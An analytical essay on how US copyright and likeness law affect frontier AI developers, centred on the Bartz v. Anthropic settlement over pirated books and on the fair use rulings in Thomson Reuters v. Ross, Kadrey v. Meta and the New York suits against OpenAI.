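# Copyright and likeness law as unintended regulation of frontier AI

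## What copyright and likeness law control, and what would count as governing AI

Copyright lets an author, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, control the copying of a creative work. Likeness law is a looser set of rules, mostly state law in the United States, that lets people control the use of their name, voice and face. Lawmakers wrote both with books, records, films and advertisements in mind. Both now also apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies copy enormous quantities of text, music and images and their products can imitate real people.

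Safety-focused regulation, meaning law aimed at severe harm from advanced AI, works through testing, safety plans, incident reports or limits on release. Copyright and likeness law contain none of these measures. They let private rights holders (authors, publishers, record labels, studios and performers) bring claims against whoever copies their work or imitates them. These claims might still influence what developers build, or they might only decide who gets a share of the money.

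### What copyright covers

US copyright protects any original work once someone has fixed it in a tangible form. The categories in the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* include literary works, music, choreography, films and buildings. These requirements are easy to meet, and the Canadian law professor Carys Craig (2025) notes in *The AI-Copyright Trap* that the rules protecting a bestselling novelist apply equally to tweets, selfies and a doctor's photograph of a wound. So most of what people have recently put on the open internet is somebody's copyrighted work. In *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, the legal scholar Micaela Mantegna (2024) quotes a submission in which OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that it could not train today's leading models without such material.

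Copyright protects only expression, so anyone may use facts, ideas, methods or an artist's style. The standard jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of unprotected facts.

This limit matters for AI because the knowledge and abilities that make a model dangerous, such as how to make a toxin or break into a network, are facts and methods. A developer may infringe a chemist's copyright by copying sentences from a textbook, but nobody owns the chemistry those sentences describe. Copyright can therefore restrict a dangerous capability only indirectly, through the text that describes it.

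### Where the copying happens

To prove infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Building and running a model involves several separate acts of copying, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) examines one at a time. The Office released the report in May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version, and HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) noted that no final version had followed the Trump administration's firing of the Librarian of Congress, which left the report's weight as policy uncertain. Its account of how the copying happens is less contested.

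To collect training data, developers download pages and books, move them between machines, convert formats and create filtered subsets, and each step makes a copy. Deleting the data afterwards does not undo the infringement. Hardly anyone who wrote to the Office disputed this. Developers then copy the dataset to fast storage and feed it to the model in batches that sit briefly in memory. Courts disagree on how long data must stay in memory to count as a copy (one found that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too brief), but the answer matters little for a company that already holds a full copy on disk.

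The main dispute is over whether a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain copies of the training data. Google and OpenAI told the Office that they do not. Rights holders pointed to models that reproduce their works nearly word for word, including 500 examples of song lyrics that music publishers collected for a suit against the AI company Anthropic. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) suggest a way to resolve the dispute. They argue that the patterns a model learns range from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the text itself. For example, when researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the model assigned a 20% probability to "green" and more than 90% to each word after that.

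The Copyright Office largely sided with Cooper and Grimmelmann. If a model can reproduce a work that the user's prompt did not supply, the work must exist in the weights in some form. The best counterargument is that models are much smaller than their training data. The image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up some 80,000 gigabytes. This difference shows that a model cannot hold all of its training data, but it could still hold some of it.

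If weights contain copies, everyone who copies the weights may infringe, including people who had no part in the training. Users had downloaded one version of Llama 3 over 6 million times in one month. Courts have split along the lines the Office suggests. In 2023 a judge called the claim that Llama was itself an infringing work "nonsensical", in a case where the authors who sued had not alleged copied outputs. In 2024 another judge let artists proceed against a firm that had only downloaded and used Stable Diffusion.

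Copying continues after a model is released. Many products look up documents when a user asks a question and paste the text into the model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, particularly worries news publishers. Some outputs also closely match existing film stills, characters or articles.

### Fair use and the remedies

Much of this copying would infringe if developers had no defence. In the United States the main one is fair use, which permits some copying without consent. (The European Union relies on a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for automated analysis unless the owner opts out.) Judges created fair use, Congress wrote it into the 1976 Copyright Act, and a court applying it must consider four factors:

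- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much the copier took, and how important that part was to the whole
- the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

No formula combines the four fair use factors, and the copier carries the burden of proof. Courts applying the first factor mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Some also ask whether the copier obtained the work lawfully. The Copyright Office thinks courts should judge each use separately, so training might be fair use even if retrieval is not.

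The copyright fight over AI is largely about markets. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, told the Copyright Office that unlicensed training would destroy licensing markets and flood the remaining ones with cheap substitutes. Meta answered that training identifies patterns of language and takes no protected expression. One commentator, in Brookings' *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025), had found their own book in Llama 3's training data but still thought Meta had the better case, arguing that nobody uses Llama to avoid buying the book. Brookings discloses Meta and Amazon as donors. Early rulings on books mostly favoured the developers on training itself, but not on pirated copies.

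A developer who loses an infringement suit faces the remedies in the U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*. The copyright owner can claim actual losses plus the developer's profits from the infringement, or can instead elect statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court can also issue a nationwide injunction, impound copies while the case is pending and, at the end, order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that can reproduce them. The judge has discretion over each of these orders.

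### Voices and faces

Copyright does not cover a person's voice. In April 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve" drew over fifteen million views on social media with vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, though neither had sung on it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) opens with this case and uses the term "digital replica" for such realistic computer-made imitations.

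The closest existing remedy is the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, voice or image. It grew out of the older right of privacy, and a federal appeals court named it in 1953, in a suit against the Topps Chewing Gum company. Unlike copyright, it protects a person, who need not have written or recorded anything. It is also state law and varies widely. A few states have no such right, while Indiana's covers gestures and mannerisms. In California, the game-show host Vanna White could sue over a robot that wore a blonde wig and a gown and turned letters on a board. After death, the right lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 in Indiana, and in Tennessee for as long as someone keeps using it commercially.

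The Copyright Office recommended a federal right against unauthorized replicas of a person that would cover everyone, famous or not. People would be liable for knowingly distributing such a replica, but not for only making one. Platforms could avoid liability by removing replicas after a complaint, a system called notice and takedown. These rules would apply regardless of what data a developer used or how capable its model is. A developer could mostly comply by making its products refuse to imitate real people without their consent. If likeness law shapes frontier AI, it probably does so through politics, by affecting which bills legislators are willing to pass and what they trade for them.

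### How such laws could bind a developer by accident

Copyright law affects AI most directly through training data. If developers must ask permission, some material becomes expensive and some becomes unavailable because its owners refuse. Even the first release of Stable Diffusion needed 2.3 billion images. No company can negotiate with that many owners, so it would deal with those who control large catalogues and do without the rest. Mantegna expects developers to replace good data with cheaper, worse data, which would make models less accurate and more biased.

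Statutory damages for copyright infringement accrue per work, so they grow with the dataset, and frontier developers have very large datasets. In a class action against Anthropic over 482,460 works, the statutory range was about $360 million to about $72 billion, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Damages near the top of that range could bankrupt a company, but it could treat damages near the bottom as a business expense. Because those damages pay for past copying, they need not change the next model.

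A court order could restrict an AI developer more than any payment would. Congress wrote the destruction clause for printing plates and film negatives, and whether it covers model weights depends on the memorization dispute. Milder orders already exist. In January 2025, Anthropic and the music publishers agreed to a court order requiring Anthropic to maintain guardrails against infringing outputs. Guardrails are the filters and training that stop a product from giving certain answers, so a federal court was now supervising how a deployed AI model handled song lyrics.

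Rights holders also want developers to disclose what they train on, because they cannot sue over copying they don't know about. A 2024 House bill would have required developers to give the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. The Brookings commentary calls such bills premature because courts may still rule that training is fair use, and suggests that disclosure for other purposes, such as checking for bias, belongs in a broader AI law.

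Copyright and likeness law also cause delay through years of litigation, legal review before a release, and long negotiations. Some critics of the industry welcome the delay. Craig quotes the law professor Frank Pasquale and colleagues hoping that corporate battles over copyright might "slow down these technologies".

A simpler, opposing view is that copyright only produces a rent transfer, a payment that changes who gets the income from AI but not what anyone builds. Louis Menand wrote in the New Yorker in 2024, "What we're looking at right now is a struggle over money." This view is strongest where compliance is cheap. If the law prohibits only the use of pirated books, a developer can buy a copy of each book, train on the same words and end up with much the same model. The view is weakest where copyright owners can refuse permission outright, or where a judge's order can apply to the model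 itself.

### The wrong tool, or the strongest one

Craig thinks copyright is a trap for people who want to restrain AI. She says three beliefs lead people into it: that anything valuable must belong to someone, that copying is wrong in itself, and that stronger copyright supports struggling artists. She objects to the last because publishers and labels usually own the rights and so collect the money, and an individual's share of a fee spread over billions of works would be tiny. She also argues that licensing costs would leave only the richest companies able to build the best models, without stopping those companies. She would rather use privacy law for privacy harms, antitrust for corporate power, tax for inequality and labour law for workers.

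Mantegna reaches a similar conclusion by considering lawsuits. She argues that artists would face a "litigation treadmill", suing one developer after another while new models appear and engineers design around the last verdict. Payment by contribution would require tracing an output to its sources in a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which she doubts anyone could do.

These are good arguments about creators, and I find them hard to answer on that ground.

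## Bartz v. Anthropic: a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books

Craig and Mantegna doubt that copyright helps artists, but whether it changes what frontier developers do is a separate question. The best evidence on that so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which ended in the largest publicly reported copyright settlement in US history. In August 2024, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in federal court in San Francisco. They accused it of copying pirated books on a huge scale. A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and kept all its models.

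### How Anthropic got its books

Judge William Alsup set out the history in a June 2025 order. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The company then turned to shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books and papers. It downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022. Anthropic put the files in a central library that it meant to keep indefinitely, whether or not it trained on a given book.

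In early 2024 Anthropic changed how it acquired books. It hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic added the scans to the library that held the pirated files, and staff selected sets of books from it for training.

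### A ruling that split the copies

Anthropic asked Alsup to rule before trial that all of this was fair use. He instead considered each kind of copying separately, much as the Copyright Office had recommended a month earlier.

Judge Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, which made this part of the case easier for Anthropic. They argued that models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

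He also allowed the scanning, on narrower grounds. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, so the number of copies stayed the same.

Alsup ruled differently on the pirated library. He treated building a permanent collection as a separate use from any later training, and he found nothing transformative about it. Anthropic had kept the files even after deciding not to train on them again. He wrote that buying a print copy later did not excuse the earlier download, though it might reduce the damages. He sent this part of the case to trial.

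On this reasoning, liability depends on how a company got the file and hardly at all on what it built. The judges in *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reasoned differently, and no appeals court reviewed Alsup's order because the parties settled first.

### From three authors to 482,460 works

In July 2025 Alsup let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone who owned the reproduction rights in a qualifying book from LibGen or PiLiMi, but he left out Books3. A qualifying book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a registration with the Copyright Office, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The book had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

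Applying those conditions, the lawyers narrowed some seven million downloaded copies to a list of 482,460 works, about 7%. Registration matters because US law generally denies statutory damages to owners who register too late. Many authors got nothing because their publishers had never registered the copyrights.

Statutory damages are counted per work, regardless of how many times the defendant copied it. A jury would have chosen the award within the statutory limits.

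| Award per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Floor for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The top figure is 200 times the ordinary minimum, and nothing in the statute tells a jury where in that range to land.

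### Why a company that had won on training still settled

Anthropic's victory on training removed no works from the list. The download alone was enough for an award, so the company's maximum liability remained $72 billion.

The evidence on wilfulness was also bad for Anthropic. Alsup's order quoted internal material showing that the company had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". A jury could easily have concluded that Anthropic knew the risk and kept the files anyway.

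Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, the same week it filed the settlement. An award of about $27,000 per work, which is within the range for non-wilful infringement, would have used up the entire round.

Anthropic also had little time, because Alsup had set the trial for December 2025 and in August refused to pause the case for an appeal, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025). Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the class certification, but the court had not yet ruled. A company that loses at trial normally has to post security to delay collection of the judgment while it appeals, which would have been hard with a verdict larger than its bank balance.

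By a rough calculation, Anthropic needed to see only a small chance of a large award to justify the deal. A 10% chance of a $30,000 award per work would by itself mean an expected loss of about $1.5 billion, as would a 2% chance of the maximum award for wilful infringement.

The authors had reasons to accept roughly 2% of the maximum. The appeals court might have broken up the class, or a jury might still have found the downloads to be fair use, and either outcome could have left class members with nothing. Even if they had won a multi-billion-dollar award, it might not have survived. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, noted that courts have seen a possible constitutional problem when a large class collects statutory damages.

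### What the settlement required

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), class members gave up claims over Anthropic's torrenting, scanning, keeping and training on the listed works up to August 25, 2025. The release excludes claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did after that date. It is not a licence to torrent, scan or train on any work. Anthropic denied wrongdoing throughout.

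Apart from the payment, Anthropic's main duty was to destroy the books it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies of them. The settlement exempts files that Anthropic must preserve under another legal obligation, which matters because the company faces several other copyright suits.

The settlement's destruction requirement did not cover any model. One class member asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, and another asked for an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled both objections in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) because they went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. She cited Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released models was trained on any part of the two pirated datasets.

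That statement comes from Anthropic, and no trial tested it. It covers only released models, not internal research, and it does not mention Books3. But if it is accurate, even a judge willing to order the destruction of models trained on the LibGen and PiLiMi files would have found no commercial product to destroy.

### Where the money is now

Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, an unusually high rate for a class action. She cut the lawyers' fees to $101.5 million from the $187.5 million they had requested. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) includes the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work.

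Much of the settlement money goes to publishers. By default, a publisher that still holds the rights to a trade book splits the payment evenly with the author. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million. Many authors were furious about the publishers' share, and some pointed out that their publishers had already earned back the advance.

Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments:

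- $300 million after preliminary approval, which it paid on October 2, 2025
- $300 million within five business days of final approval
- $450 million by September 2026
- $450 million by September 2027, with both of the last two instalments falling due earlier if the company raised enough money

Anthropic's fundraising triggered both acceleration clauses. A private financing of $5 billion or more moved the third instalment's due date up to within 30 days of final approval, and class counsel reported that Anthropic paid it on August 19, according to the investor research page *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The last instalment was tied to a public share offering of at least $10 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the final $450 million is due within 30 days of the offering's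 close, about nine months early.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, claimants could expect a first payment of about 70% in the week of November 23 and the rest after Anthropic's last deposit. The first payment seems to have gone out on time. The technology reporter Hamza Faisal (2026) put it at $2,203.56 per work in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*.

Some litigation continues. Two law firms that the judge left out of the fee award have appealed, but under the agreement, fee appeals cannot delay payments to authors. A class member who thought the settlement too small filed a notice of appeal on August 31, but the first payments still went out. Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and about 100 of the authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own suits. Even at the statutory maximum for wilful infringement, awards on all 1,802 works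 would total about $270 million.

### Could suits like this cripple American AI?

While Bartz v. Anthropic was heading for trial, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy and in Lawfare that copyright suits could cripple the US AI industry. Technology trade groups made a similar argument to the Ninth Circuit.

The settlement does not seem to have slowed Anthropic. The company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 two months after that. In mid-2025 it reported revenue at an annual rate of about $5 billion, so the settlement equalled between three and four months of sales. By May 2026 the rate had passed $47 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, and the settlement equalled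 about twelve days of sales. That spring investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

The company's cash position changed just as much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before the share sale. The company had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than 500 times the settlement.

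But this only shows that the settlement did no visible damage, whereas Baker worried about what a court might award. That worry was reasonable for Anthropic in 2025. If a jury had awarded the ordinary maximum, Anthropic would have owed more than it raised in its latest funding round, at a time when it was spending heavily to keep up with much richer rivals.

The claim about the whole industry is much weaker. If a verdict had bankrupted Anthropic, its model weights, computing contracts and staff would still have been valuable, and a competitor or its creditors could have put them back into use. Google and Meta could have paid a $14.5 billion judgment out of ordinary profits.

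The danger also shrank quickly, because the number of pirated books on the list was fixed while Anthropic kept growing. By October 2026 it held enough cash to pay even the $72.4 billion maximum. Statutory damages for past copying are therefore most dangerous to a young developer that copied a lot before it earned much. This fits Craig's concern that strong copyright favours the richest companies, although she was writing about licence fees.

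Music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion in their second case against Anthropic. That is about 2% of the cash Mowshowitz counted. It would now take many such cases, or a court order against training itself, to threaten the company.

### A six-week delay as a yardstick

The payment was enormous by the standards of copyright law, but it had no obvious effect on the development of Claude. By comparison, Anthropic delayed work on a model without any court involved. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from its main body of data.) Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), and that no incident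 had prompted the delay.

This is a small step. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Still, it changed when a frontier model gets trained and gave the company time to work on the problems that safety-focused regulation targets. By contrast, there is no sign that *Bartz* delayed a training run.

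One advantage of copyright in this comparison is that it binds companies that would rather not comply, so the $1.5 billion settlement did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic chose its delay and can end it at any time. Only a month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

### What did change: buying the books

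The only conduct the law clearly affected is how Anthropic gets books. The lawsuit was only part of the cause, because the company started buying and scanning print copies about six months before the authors sued. The internal remark about "legal reasons" suggests that the prospect of liability was enough to prompt the change. The suit then forced Anthropic to delete the pirated files it still held and to pay a publicly known sum for having taken them.

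Buying the books would have cost Anthropic far less than the settlement. In Shirin Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, Georgia Tech professor Deven Desai said that books average about $20 each and that "They should've just bought them." At that price, the 482,460 listed works would have cost under $10 million, so Anthropic paid about 155 times what they would have cost to buy. All seven million books would have cost around $140 million before scanning, which is affordable for any frontier developer but probably not for a university lab.

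An author earns one ordinary royalty when a developer buys a new copy of a book and nothing when it buys a second-hand one, since US law lets the owner of a lawful copy resell it without paying the author again. Authors therefore receive less from the method Alsup approved than from the settlement, while the developer gets the same text. The method also works only for material that someone sells, and there is no second-hand market for a newspaper archive behind a paywall or a studio's unreleased recordings.

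The settlement also leaves Anthropic's current practice open to legal challenge, because class members kept the right to sue over anything the company has done with their books since August 25, 2025. If a higher court rejects Alsup's view of training or scanning, the 482,460 works in the settlement could be back in dispute.

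## The fair use rulings and whether a court could forbid training

A higher court that disagreed with Alsup could draw on other rulings. Two other trial judges have decided whether training an AI system on copyrighted text is fair use, and their reasoning differed from his and from each other's. The first appeals court to consider the question sided with the copyright owner. None of these rulings has stopped a frontier developer from training on any material.

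Copyright could not support a general ban on training. A judge can forbid a company to copy the works of the people who sued, and might order it to destroy a model that contains those works, but the company could still train on everything else.

### A legal search engine loses

In May 2020 Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that wanted to sell lawyers a smarter search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law in an opinion, and Thomson Reuters holds the copyright in them.

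Ross's AI product did not generate text. A lawyer typed a question in plain English, and the system searched about ten million court opinions, which are not under copyright, and returned relevant passages. To teach the system which passages answered which questions, Ross paid a contractor for about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

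Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left fair use to a jury in 2023. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters over 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he thought the third factor (how much the copier took) favoured Ross, because what counts is how much of the work reaches the public. The fourth factor, market harm, favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross threatened both Westlaw and a possible future market in licensing legal data for AI training. Bibas let Ross appeal before trial because he considered the issues "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

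The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, heard the case on June 11, 2026 and affirmed on September 29. In the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied material from a company it meant to replace, for a very similar purpose. It ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

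That April, the same court had thought it was probably fair use for the website UpCodes to republish building standards word for word after governments wrote them into law. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, points out that the standards body had failed to prove that UpCodes took its customers. Ross's lawyers, by contrast, conceded at the hearing that "at some level" Ross's product and Thomson Reuters's are the same to a user.

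The Third Circuit stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to use its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), published before the hearing, listed other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including that legal summaries are not very creative and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. The ruling binds only courts in the Third Circuit, and the big generative AI cases are in New York and California.

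Still, the title of Madigan's (2026) Copyright Alliance article, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, seems right on one point. Frontier developers rely heavily on the argument that their products rarely reproduce the text they learned from, but Ross lost even though its product gave users only court opinions, never headnotes.

The opposing complaint is that headnotes deserve little or no copyright protection. The merger doctrine denies protection to wording when there are only a few sensible ways to express an idea, and there are only a few ways to state a rule of law accurately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong. If that criticism is correct, the error matters much less for novels or reporting than for headnotes.

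Ross closed in January 2021, about eight months after Thomson Reuters sued and four years before any judge rejected its defence. The company said the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise money.

### Why Meta won in front of a judge who thought it might be wrong

*Kadrey v. Meta* had the opposite outcome, although the judge was much less friendly to AI developers than Alsup. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had got from shadow libraries. In June 2025, two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same San Francisco court ruled for Meta.

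Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but said that market harm mattered more. He considered three ways the authors might have suffered it.

- Llama might reproduce their books. It did not, since even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than 50 words from any of them.
- Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria called this circular, because owners are entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair in the first place. Bibas had counted just such a lost market against Ross.
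- Llama could help people produce an enormous number of competing books, so that readers buy fewer of the originals. This is the "market dilution" theory.

Chhabria thought that plaintiffs would often win by arguing market dilution. He expected dilution to matter more for some works than for others, since AI novels would hardly reduce Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, because that does not enable millions of people to produce competing books in minutes.

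The authors lost because they barely mentioned dilution and had no real evidence of it. Chhabria wrote that they "made the wrong arguments" and that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. The ruling covered only the thirteen authors, because they had not sued on behalf of a class.

Critics say that dilution isn't a copyright harm. The law professor Sag (2026) argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that copyright protects expression and does not shield authors from competition. If a model helps somebody write a different novel, that novel does not infringe just because it competes for the same readers. Sag also points out that Chhabria's discussion of dilution was dicta, meaning it was not needed to decide the case and is not binding. However, the Copyright Office has endorsed the dilution theory, and the text of the fourth factor refers broadly to the "value"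 of the work.

Causation would also be hard to prove. A romance novelist whose sales fall could blame cheap AI romances, but a model that had never seen her books would have produced much the same competing books. Her best answer is that courts ask what would happen if everybody copied as the defendant did, and if nobody's romance novels were free to use, the models might write worse romances. Any trial on dilution would need evidence on whether they would.

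Dilution is the only fair use theory under which liability would grow with a model's capabilities. A model that writes better can flood the market more effectively, which weakens its developer's defence. That resembles regulation of capability, but only of the capability to write things people would otherwise buy. The theory would not apply to a model that could help design a pathogen but wrote terrible fiction.

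Chhabria called the suggestion that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that if developers need copyrighted books as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

### The New York cases

The next ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases and sent them to Stein, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

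OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say the companies made unlicensed copies to build products that compete with the originals. This dispute is closer to Ross than the book cases were, because some people ask a chatbot for the news instead of reading a newspaper.

The two sides also disagree about how often ChatGPT repeats articles. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, a little over one per million, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that serves authors. The Times had attached a hundred examples of near-verbatim text to its original complaint, but it got them by prompting GPT-4 with the openings of its own articles. Ordinary users may rarely extract articles, even though the model can reproduce them when someone tries to get them.

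Stein could also treat training and the retrieval of web pages separately, as the Copyright Office recommended. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side and told the court that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but its retrieval probably was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals, some filed jointly. The organisations Hendrix lists are mostly publishers, unions, libraries, technology trade groups and investors, as one would expect in a dispute over payment. On September 1 the Justice Department also filed a 20-page statement urging Stein to rule that training is fair use. Its lawyers wrote that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage", as Albanese (2026) reported in *U.S. Department of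 Justice Files Legal Brief*. Sag calls the filing a huge victory for OpenAI but notes that the judge is free to ignore it.

The potential damages are much larger than in *Bartz*. The news plaintiffs assert 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. That comes to $8.1 billion at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 and $324 billion at the ordinary maximum of $30,000.

Those figures depend heavily on how the judge counts works. US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when setting statutory damages, and each issue of a newspaper is arguably a compilation. A hundred years of daily issues would then be only about 36,500 works, with a minimum award of about $27 million. How the court counts works could therefore affect OpenAI's finances more than some of the fair use arguments.

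Briefing in the authors' case was complete by November 24, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), but Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing. Whoever loses will presumably appeal.

### What it would take to destroy a model

Suppose Stein, or another judge, rejects fair use. Several more things would have to happen before a developer lost a model.

For a court to order a model destroyed, the infringement would have to involve the model. In *Bartz* the unlawful act was keeping a pirated library, so Anthropic destroyed the library. A plaintiff who wants the weights destroyed must show that the training infringed copyright or that the weights contain copies of the plaintiff's work.

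The court would then have to reach a final judgment before it could order copies destroyed under the destruction clause. Judges can impound copies earlier, but none has impounded a frontier model.

Next, the weights would have to fit the wording of the statute. They could count as infringing copies, or as "other articles" that someone can use to reproduce copies, like a printing plate. But by OpenAI's figure of 24 in 20 million, a language model almost never reproduces an article, so a judge might hesitate to treat the weights like a plate made for printing a book.

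Even then the judge could decline to order destruction, because the statute provides only that a court "may" do so and permits some "other reasonable disposition" instead. A filter that blocks the plaintiffs' text would be the obvious compromise, and Anthropic already agreed to something like it in the music publishers' case.

An injunction against future copying has its own test. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, a plaintiff has had to show four things:

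- it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired
- money would not be adequate compensation
- the balance of hardships favours an order
- an order would not harm the public interest

A newspaper would have a hard time showing that the public interest favors an injunction against a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The Supreme Court has also warned against automatic injunctions. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), which the Times lost, freelance writers proved that publishers had put their articles into databases without permission. The Court said that this did not necessarily entitle them to an order removing the articles, and that the parties or the courts could work out payment.

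In its 2023 complaint, the Times asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its work. No court has granted such an order against a frontier developer. Music publishers asked a California federal court for a narrower order that would have barred Anthropic from training on their lyrics while their suit was pending. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025. She found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, and that the scope of the proposed order was unclear because the list of songs it would protect kept growing.

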